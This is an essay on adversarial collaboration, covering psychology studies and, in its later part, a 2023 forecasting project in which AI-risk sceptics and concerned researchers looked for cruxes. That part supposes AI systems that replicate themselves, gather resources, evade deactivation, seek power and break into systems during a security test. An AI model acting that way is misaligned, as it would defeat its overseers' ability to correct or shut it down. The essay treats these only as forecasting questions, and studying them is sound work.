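Clark and Tetlock met in January 2021 on a conference panel about political bias in psychology. According to *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022), Tetlock had long recommended adversarial collaboration but had never taken part in one. The two founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which recruits rivals, helps them agree on a design and usually supplies the arbiter. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which also pays for the consciousness experiments, funds the project and hopes the project's first studies will be among the most talked-about in the social sciences this decade.

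By July 2022 the project had ten studies under way, with several dozen researchers from about 30 institutions. In December 2025 the Adversarial Collaboration Project's *Research* listed nine main studies. The table gives a newer status for the first study, which was still listed as under review.

| Question | Position |
|---|---|
| Are conservatives slower to change their beliefs? | Published in 2025 |
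| Do accuracy prompts work across party lines? | Published in 2024 |
| Is there systematic censorship in social science? | Published |
| Does implicit racial bias predict discrimination? | Registered report under review |
| Does the choice of analyst affect the findings? | Analysis plan preregistered |
| Is reasoning socially motivated? | In progress |
| Is psychological science politically biased? | In progress |
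| How do people judge a person's moral character? | In progress |
| Do partisan motives drive the sharing of misinformation? | In progress |

The Adversarial Collaboration Project has finished three studies in about four and a half years, a slow start for a group that wants to change a whole discipline. At that pace, it would need about 90 years to get through the 60 debates on the 2024 list. The project also supports eight smaller or related studies, and at least two have led to publications. It offers early-career rivals up to $5,000 to collect data if they preregister opposing predictions. The project's *Announcements* reports one award for 2023 and another for 2024.

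The project was still running in January 2026, but it was small. The Adversarial Collaboration Project's *Research Team* lists Clark as executive director, Tetlock as chair of the board, two senior researchers, two doctoral students and two undergraduates.

### Are conservatives more rigid?

The first study in the table addressed the dispute about rigidity. Early in 2022, in a thread reposted on Upcarta, Clark described the question as whether conservatives change their beliefs less than liberals when new information contradicts them. Some of the rivals expected more rigidity on the right, some expected rigidity not to depend on ideology, and some expected more rigidity at both extremes.

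Shauna Bowes, Clark and colleagues ran two preregistered studies with more than 6,000 Americans and measured how much people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People at the political extremes were also slightly more rigid, though less consistently in the first study than in the second.

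The result also depended on how conservatism was measured. People who called themselves conservative in general, or on social questions, were slightly more rigid, while economic conservatism generally made no difference. A team that had used only one of these measures could have published a clear answer either way. The article, published in *Political Psychology*, is subtitled "The answer depends on the question", as listed in Wharton's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*. The direction of the effect did depend on the question, but none of the differences was large enough to support sweeping claims about how conservatives or liberals think.

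### Do accuracy prompts work on both sides?

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether news is true, for example by asking them to judge one headline before they decide which others to share. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that such prompts improve what people share. Steven Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden doubted that the prompts worked as well for American conservatives, who had seemed to barely respond in some studies.

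Cameron Martel worked with both camps and Clark on *On the efficacy of accuracy prompts across partisan lines* (2024), published in *Psychological Science*. They pooled 21 experiments with nearly 28,000 participants and analysed them in 70 ways, varying the type of prompt, the measure of political leaning and the rules for excluding participants. They measured how much more willing people were to share true headlines than false ones.

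Prompts improved this among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, so the strongest form of the doubt was wrong. But in half of the analyses, prompts helped Democrats or liberals significantly more, as the doubters had suspected. Because the 70 analyses reuse the same experiments, these 35 significant results are much weaker evidence than 35 separate studies would be. They do show how the two camps could disagree in good faith, since each could point to reasonable analyses that favoured its view. The consistent improvement among Republicans or conservatives matters more to a company deciding whether to use prompts.

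### Why do students want to restrict speakers?

Diehl and colleagues, the German team mentioned earlier for its 20% benchmark, worked independently of the Pennsylvania project. The team's two sides also disagreed about students' motives. The original researchers suspected hostility to conservative views, while the critics suspected concern for academic standards and vulnerable groups.

In the first experiment, 1,003 students read about planned talks on subjects such as gender identity and the Muslim headscarf. The researchers randomly varied four features of the talks. Support for cancelling a talk was 31 percentage points higher when the speaker took a conservative view rather than a progressive one. It was 7 points higher when a journalist gave an opinion than when a professor presented research, and also 7 points higher when the talk included a policy recommendation. Criticism of the talk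 by campus groups made no difference.

Students might already have associated conservative views with harm, in which case the 31 points could reflect concern for others. The team therefore ran a second experiment, with 1,117 new students, in which some descriptions spelled out the harm that either kind of view could do. The conservative view still added 20 points, while the information about harm added only 4. If the collaboration had ended there, the original researchers would have won fairly clearly.

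But telling students about harm doesn't show how much harm they see, so in the third experiment 1,233 students rated each statement's harmfulness themselves. Their ratings accounted for only part of the effect of a conservative view, between 49% and 66% depending on the restriction. Diehl and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports both sides.

That conclusion is fair, but the split is less exact than the percentages suggest. The researchers could assign views at random but not perceptions of harm, and students may call a statement harmful because they dislike its politics. The article acknowledges that these perceptions can be biased. The critics could reply that the remaining effect may include worries that a single rating of harm didn't capture.

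The full results make the 20% benchmark look weaker. About 45% of students would allow protests even against a professor presenting progressive research, so every kind of speaker exceeds the benchmark on that measure. It is also doubtful that allowing a protest counts as restricting academic freedom, since protesters have a right to speak too.

### A result that is still waiting

The Pennsylvania study of motivated reasoning had its first result by 2022. One camp thought people are fairly good at judging information impartially, and the other thought they favour what they want to believe. Clark told Berger that people noticed differences in quality equally well whether or not they disliked the conclusion, but rated unwelcome information lower overall.

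The rivals were already designing a second experiment in July 2022. More than three years later, the project still listed the study as in progress.

### What journals and funders have done

The psychology journal *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* (AMPPS) has invited adversarial collaborations for a special collection. Its *Call for Papers* particularly invites replications that one side expects to succeed and the other to fail, along with disputes about research methods. Authors can ask the Pennsylvania project about funding and advice. The journal reviews their papers under its usual rules, so the call brings adversarial collaborations attention but does not make them easier to publish. No figures on submissions seem to be public, and none of the studies described above appeared in AMPPS.

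No journal seems to have adopted Kahneman's stronger idea of requiring critics and authors to try to work together. Teams that do work together can count on little help, as Jussim's joint replication of the study on bias in hiring scientists shows. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the original study but rejected the plan for the joint replication, which then went to a smaller journal. A rejection can have many reasons, and the same journal later published the study by Diehl and colleagues. But a journal that publishes a disputed finding could reasonably promise to consider any sound plan to test it that both sides agree on.

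Among funders, the Templeton World Charity Foundation has done by far the most. In *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects*, it calls the method its "signature approach to grantmaking". Besides the Pennsylvania project and the consciousness experiments, it has supported five psychologists with competing models of how people judge one another and which traits matter most. A further grant, described in *Next-generation Adversarial Collaboration*, will fund work on how to bring in researchers who want to challenge what the first group of rivals agreed. This is a sensible use of money because a compromise among five leading theorists can become a new orthodoxy.

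The largest potential funder is the American government. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "Gold Standard Science", and in June the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told federal agencies how to carry it out. Agencies "shall support innovative methods to promote constructive skepticism" (OSTP, 2025). The guidance mentions adversarial collaborations only as an example of these methods, so an agency can comply without funding any.

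The first responses suggest that agencies will use this freedom. The National Science Foundation's plan, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2025), promises staff training, more acceptance of negative results and new wording on "differences of scientific opinion", but never mentions adversarial collaboration. The foundation receives over 40,000 proposals a year, so even a small programme there could exceed everything the campaign has achieved. The US Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* includes a softer version of the idea, encouraging collaboration among researchers with differing viewpoints. Agencies had to report progress by September 2026, but none seems to have announced a grant programme for joint studies.

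Government backing may also put some researchers off. Diehl and colleagues note that governments have used claims of ideological bias to justify attacks on universities, and an academic who fears such attacks may distrust any method the White House recommends. In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, however, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025), a group of researchers and journal editors, welcome the emphasis on constructive scepticism but want criticisms to meet the same standards as the original claims. A joint study holds both sides to the same standards almost automatically, because the critic and the author sign the same plan.

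### Why researchers hesitate

Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has done a couple of joint studies, thinks the campaigners are right in principle but unrealistic in practice. In many disputes, he says, the two sides have worked hard to destroy each other and will not want to spend years working together. He found that the method works best among people who like each other and are curious about whether they are right. Jussim replied, correctly, that this is a practical difficulty and not an argument against the method, but a campaign to change what people do has to overcome such difficulties.

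If Ferguson is right, the most bitter disputes are the least likely to get a joint test. Isch and colleagues suspect that the weakest theories may not get one either, because their proponents have the most to fear. They suggest inviting a theory's less prominent supporters when its main proponent declines. This could produce a good test, but the proponent could then say that the substitutes had misunderstood the theory. An editor could reduce this problem by inviting the proponent to comment on the plan before anyone collects data, and recording any refusal.

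Some researchers may refuse to collaborate on policy questions for moral reasons. Ferguson asks why anyone would help an opponent they consider morally wrong if the result might support the wrong policy. Tetlock has a similar worry about rivals with different standards of proof. Someone who thinks it far worse to overlook discrimination than to see it where there is none will demand much stronger evidence for a null result than for a positive one. He calls this a moral rather than a scientific commitment and admits he doesn't know how to get past it. Rivals could at least state their standards in advance, so that readers can see whether the rivals disagree about the facts or about which mistake is worse.

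Tetlock also says that the ideal form of the method needs a powerful central authority that can press both sides to be reasonable, but Clark has had to rely on gentle persuasion. Funders and editors have more leverage because they can withhold money or publication, though Ferguson doubts that it would be right to force people to collaborate. Rewards seem better than orders, since a reluctant rival can ruin a joint study by answering emails slowly.

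Existing rewards mostly favour public disputes over joint studies. Ferguson says that hostile comments and replies are often the most enjoyable articles to read, and that editors have largely confirmed to him that they sell. American Scientist also blames a system that rewards novelty and discourages null results. In slides from a talk on the method, Clark (2022) answered that joint studies help a career in the long term and earn researchers a reputation for caring about the truth. That may hold for a professor with a permanent post, but a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract can't wait four years for an article. A $5,000 award can pay for data but doesn't cover the researcher's time.

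Supporters reply that the early arguments save time later, because reviewers find less to object to. Nobody has measured whether this makes up for the delay. Language models could shorten the early stage by saving rivals weeks of drafting, though the rivals would still have to accept the experiment's design. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used these models to organize a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd, and to propose experiments that might settle it.

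Journals may also undervalue qualified conclusions such as "both sides were partly right". The studies on rigidity, accuracy prompts and academic freedom all reached conclusions of this kind and were published in good journals, so the problem can be overcome. But nobody knows how many similar studies were never published.

One participant also complained to Isch and colleagues that the method "pushes the idea that there are two (and only two) 'sides'" to a dispute. The study of rigidity avoided this by testing three hypotheses, and the memory project had three teams. Each extra position adds another set of predictions and more people who must approve the design, so rivals will be tempted to leave one out.

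Abandoned projects are the hardest to assess because they usually leave no record. The Pennsylvania project deserves credit for publicly listing its unfinished studies. Funders could go further and require researchers to register every joint study when it starts and, if they abandon it, to explain why in a paragraph. Researchers would then know how often the method fails, and whether the usual cause is disagreement over the design, disagreement over the results or a clash of personalities.

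### Has practice changed?

The campaign has clearly influenced some researchers outside its own circle. In *Subjective Freedom of Speech*, Menzner and Traunmüller (2022) studied why many Germans feel they can't speak freely. They used adversarial collaboration to keep their political biases in check and cited Clark and Tetlock for the idea. Their version was mild, because although their politics differed, they preregistered a single list of hypotheses. Three years later, Traunmüller was one of the original researchers in the study by Diehl and colleagues, in which his critics helped test claims he had published. That study had separate predictions for each side and a referee.

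The campaigners for adversarial collaboration have also used it to address criticism of their own work. In 2024 critics reanalysed data from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting research for which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers are known. They argued that its tournaments let people choose which questions to answer and when, which could distort the apparent benefits of training and teamwork. Wharton's Mack Institute then funded a joint study of the question, described in the institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*.

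Beyond such cases, there is little sign of a new norm. Isch and colleagues still called joint studies the exception in 2025. The practice also depends on a few unusually willing scientists. Pennycook, Rand, Van Bavel and the psychologist Eric Uhlmann each belong to three of the Pennsylvania project's nine main teams.

Jussim is hopeful because preregistration and open data spread quickly after reformers had demanded them for years with little effect. But an adversarial collaboration requires a willing opponent, while a researcher can preregister a study alone in an afternoon. Clark told Berger that scholars should consider an adversarial collaboration whenever their results contradict someone else's. In a later survey, she, Isch and Tetlock more modestly described the method as a targeted strategy for selected debates. Journals and funders could plausibly make that narrower use normal by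 choosing a few important disputes each year, paying for the rivals' time and promising to publish the result.

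## What has the method achieved in disputes about AI risk?

The disputes described so far were about things that researchers could measure, but nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger, and gave them the more modest task of working out why they disagreed.

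The project followed a larger tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists spent four months discussing threats to humanity with "superforecasters", generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's forecasts much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments, so the 2023 project gave a smaller group more time and help.

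### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in detail, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%.

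Choosing participants this way made large changes of mind less likely, because the sceptics had already heard one attempt to persuade them and kept their forecasts low.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and related material on the risks of AI. Most of them attended three question sessions with experts on those risks. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching course in sceptical arguments for the concerned group, so the project was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned people would.

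Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute, such as whether AI systems will be able to copy themselves and resist deactivation by 2030. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into precise questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four more detailed questions.

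This arrangement was looser than a laboratory collaboration. The rivals ran no experiment and did not sign the report, which the organisers wrote using aliases for the participants. The moderators did part of an arbiter's job, but the project was not fully independent of one side. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded it, also recommended people for the concerned group, and the foundation's researchers were to rule on several unclear outcomes.

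The disputed event would also be impossible to confirm. The organisers defined an "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. Nobody in 2100 could confirm that a collapse would last that long, and after an extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

### Small changes, often for outside reasons

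| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited policy as their reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were taking the dangers more seriously than some participants had expected. Of the other three, one now gave more weight to the possibility of AI taking control without killing everyone, partly because of discussions on the forum. Another decided that early humans' effect on related species was a less alarming precedent than they had thought.

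The sceptics did not clearly move in either direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Fifteen of the 22 changed their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing error. That is a much larger share than the third who reported a change of belief to Isch and colleagues, but exact percentages also capture changes too small to mention in a survey. The project had no comparison group of similar people who only followed the news that spring, so it can't show how much of the change came from talking to the other side.

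### The next thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. Besides extinction, these included the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives the groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause at least one of them.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
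|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave this a median probability of 88%, and the sceptics gave it 90%.

They disagreed about what would happen after that. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and many important tasks to still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but would not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

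The sceptics were therefore more worried than their forecasts for 2100 suggest, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the agreement does little to help a government decide what to do in the next ten years, because the two groups differ most about timing. No one has shown that people can forecast accurately a thousand years ahead, and most of the evidence on skilled forecasters comes from questions about the next two years.

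### How to score a crux

For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would then be. The organisers worked out the remaining number, the chance of a catastrophe if the crux did not happen, from each person's overall forecast:

chance if no = (overall chance − chance of crux × chance if yes) ÷ (1 − chance of crux)

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 20% chance of happening and a crux a 35% chance of proving true. If they would raise their estimate of the risk to 28% if the crux proved true, they must lower it to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%, if the crux proves false.

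The organisers measured how far apart two probabilities are with a standard formula:

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

A crux's "value of information" is the average D between a person's new and old forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is. Its "value of discrimination" is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people, where their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). Because of the weighting, an improbable event scores low even if it would change forecasts a lot. For example, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance.

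The strongest crux for bringing the groups together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". This question was the best at narrowing the gap for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

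| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The scoring method combines their two estimates of the crux into one, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap once the answer is known is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the organisers' logarithmic measure, the disagreement falls by just over 5%, from about 0.493 to 0.466. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48.

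The fall is small because people with consistent forecasts can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. Yael's two possible future forecasts average out at today's 22.9%, and Blake's, which barely differ from each other, at 0.20%. The expected gap in percentage points shrinks only because Blake thinks the crux less likely than Yael does, which gives more weight to the answer that would lower Yael's forecast.

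A good crux is therefore an event that rivals disagree strongly about the chances of, but whose meaning they agree on. Some pairs came closer to this. Flint, a sceptic, gave the METR crux a 1% chance, while Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. Learning the answer should close about 23% of their disagreement.

The 5% figure also applies to one question at a time. Participants did not say what they would think if several cruxes came true together, so rivals could learn considerably more by 2030 than any single score suggests.

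Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was about the opinions of people like themselves. Sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the second question would not change their forecast, so its answer is expected to widen the gap between the groups' forecasts.

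### Why didn't the groups converge?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. One is that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments. They call the evidence against this "moderate" in the report's summary but "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. At the end of the project, each side could list most of the other's main arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, that humanity would survive only if many things went right. That argument directly answers the sceptics' favourite argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The organisers also did not vary how much time people spent with their opponents, so they can't say whether more would have helped.

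The second explanation is that the groups expected different things in the near future, and they did. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the American government would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, while the median sceptic gave 10%. But learning the answers would still leave the groups far apart on the risk of catastrophe. Even if METR found all three dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would put that risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

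That is evidence against any single near-term event being the source of the dispute, but only if people can predict their own reactions. The project found reasons to doubt that they can. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if two escalating AI disasters occurred. When the participants spent about an hour on essentially the same question, the median was 17%. That 20-point difference is about as large as the whole gap between the groups. Concerned participants had also generally expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but some later lowered their forecasts because of policy.

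A third explanation, that the groups have different long-term expectations, fits the forecasts better. But it partly restates the disagreement. People who expect AI to gain control in 2450 will consider a catastrophe by 2100 unlikely, and this explanation leaves open why they expect it so late.

The two sides disagreed partly about what goals advanced AI would have. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to gather resources and stop people from interfering, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that harmful goals are a small share of all possible goals, and that nobody had shown instrumental convergence in practice. The two sides found few observations that could be made before 2030 and that both would accept as settling the question.

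Finally, the groups may reason differently about the world in general. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Each group also trusted its own experts far more than the other side's.

Readers of the online summary challenged this explanation. One pointed out that a general difference in outlook would show up on other subjects too. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, they may just be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent to cite. Rosenberg and colleagues propose running a similar project on a different subject, which would help decide between these views.

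Another, simpler reason, which they mention in passing, is that the participants exchanged arguments but received little new evidence about what AI will do. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study, by contrast, changed their estimates substantially after seeing the results of large replications.

### What has happened since 2023?

Most of the questions run until 2030, so it is too early to score them all. One was whether AI would be responsible by then for solving the Collatz conjecture or an open problem from among Hilbert's problems or the Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. A solution would count if an AI had produced its key pieces in response to prompts.

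The sceptics had put the chance of this at 20%, and the concerned group at 10%. Judging by the participants' own forecasts, it should hardly affect the dispute. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The median sceptic put it at 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't. But they were considering a solution at any time before 2030, and an early one might change their forecasts more.

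The METR crux still seems open because no evaluator is known to have concluded that a model has all three abilities. It may also be hard to judge. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong argued that, for models that need specialized hardware, one version of the third condition would be much harder to meet than the other criteria and would be equivalent to work for a team of human engineers.

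One crux about power-seeking is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking autonomously. Rivals could interpret the same event differently. For example, a model might break into a real company's systems during a security test because the testers had connected it to the internet by mistake. A concerned participant could see this as the predicted warning sign, while a sceptic could reply that the model was only doing the test it had been given. The break-in alone would not meet the condition, because the developers must also try to disable or destroy the system in response.

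The table gives each group's median forecast for these three questions and one about international cooperation.

| Question, with a deadline of 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of the listed mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
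| The United States and China belong to an AI safety organisation with a budget of at least $20 million, whose leaders understand the risks in the view of alignment experts | 25% | 15% |

The 2024 report contains no later round of forecasts from the participants. A new round would take little work and need not wait until 2030, because researchers could answer each group's best question by asking superforecasters or alignment researchers what they now think. The participants' conditional forecasts are public, under aliases, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data files, so anyone could then compare the participants' new views with what they said they would conclude.

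Both superforecasters and experts underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal-level scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source that needs some caution, mentions a 2025 follow-up which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that then occurred.

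These results concern larger groups, not the 22 participants, among whom the sceptics gave the higher forecasts on both mathematics and coding. They still weaken one part of the sceptical case, because if superforecasters tend to underestimate the speed of AI progress, the sceptics' median date of 2450 for AI's dominance deserves less trust. But the sceptics could underestimate that speed and still be right that AI would have no reason to kill everyone, or that doing so would be very difficult.

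### Other joint work by people who disagree about AI

Two widely read publications of April 2025 made opposing predictions about AI. "AI 2027" predicted that AI would radically transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. "AI as Normal Technology" predicted gradual economic growth like that brought by earlier inventions. That November, five writers from the two sides published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

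Kapoor and colleagues, who are rivals in this dispute, set out what they agree on without running a new test, as Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein did in their joint comment on duration neglect. They agree that AI's economic impact will be comparable to the internet's, but that AI may still fail at routine tasks in 2029. They consider alignment unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone to make a system safe. They also favour independent audits, more openness from developers, keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and preventing it from improving itself without supervision. For a government, this agreement is more useful than the thousand-year agreement of 2023, because it shows that people with very different forecasts can support the same precautions now.

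The main factual dispute remains unresolved. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" team calls its biggest disagreement with the other side "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks this will overturn the other side's estimates of AI's limits. In the team's original scenario, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027.

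Whether AI overtakes the best researchers by the end of 2027 could make a much better crux than most of those from 2023, because the two sides disagree strongly about it and would soon have an answer. They would first have to agree on what counts as overtaking the best researchers and on what each side would conclude if it happened. Otherwise, the "AI 2027" authors could point to AI writing most of a company's code, and their rivals could point to the decisions that people still make.

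Liv Boeree used a different format, an "anti-debate", to ask Daniel Kokotajlo of "AI 2027" and Dean Ball whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market. They first argued in the usual way. Then each had to make the strongest case he could for the other's position and criticize his own, and finally they looked for a synthesis. This format avoids some of the faults of public debates, since a speaker gains nothing by caricaturing a view he will soon have to defend, but it does not commit either speaker to a prediction.

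The nearest thing to a joint experiment is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists 17 authors, including Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, they argue for testing AI on long, untidy tasks in real settings. In the first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

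The CRUX team comes from government, universities and non-profit organisations, and it does not pair two camps with opposing predictions. Its first result also has little bearing on the 2023 dispute. One question in the 2023 project was whether AI would write five apps that reached the app store's top ten and five published academic reviews. The answer would not have changed the median participant's forecast in either group.

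Declared rivals do not seem to have designed and run an experiment on AI risk together so far. The METR crux could easily be tested this way. Both sides would choose the models and agree on what counts as replicating, acquiring resources and evading deactivation. They would then record their predictions and have an arbiter repeat the test every year. Rivals could similarly test how well agents can automate AI research, by giving them the research question from an unpublished study and asking its authors to grade the answers.

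The two sides can't directly test whether a system far more capable than any human would develop goals that lead to extinction, or whether governments would react in time. Experiments on today's models provide some evidence about such goals, but they would have to agree beforehand how far the results apply to much more powerful systems.
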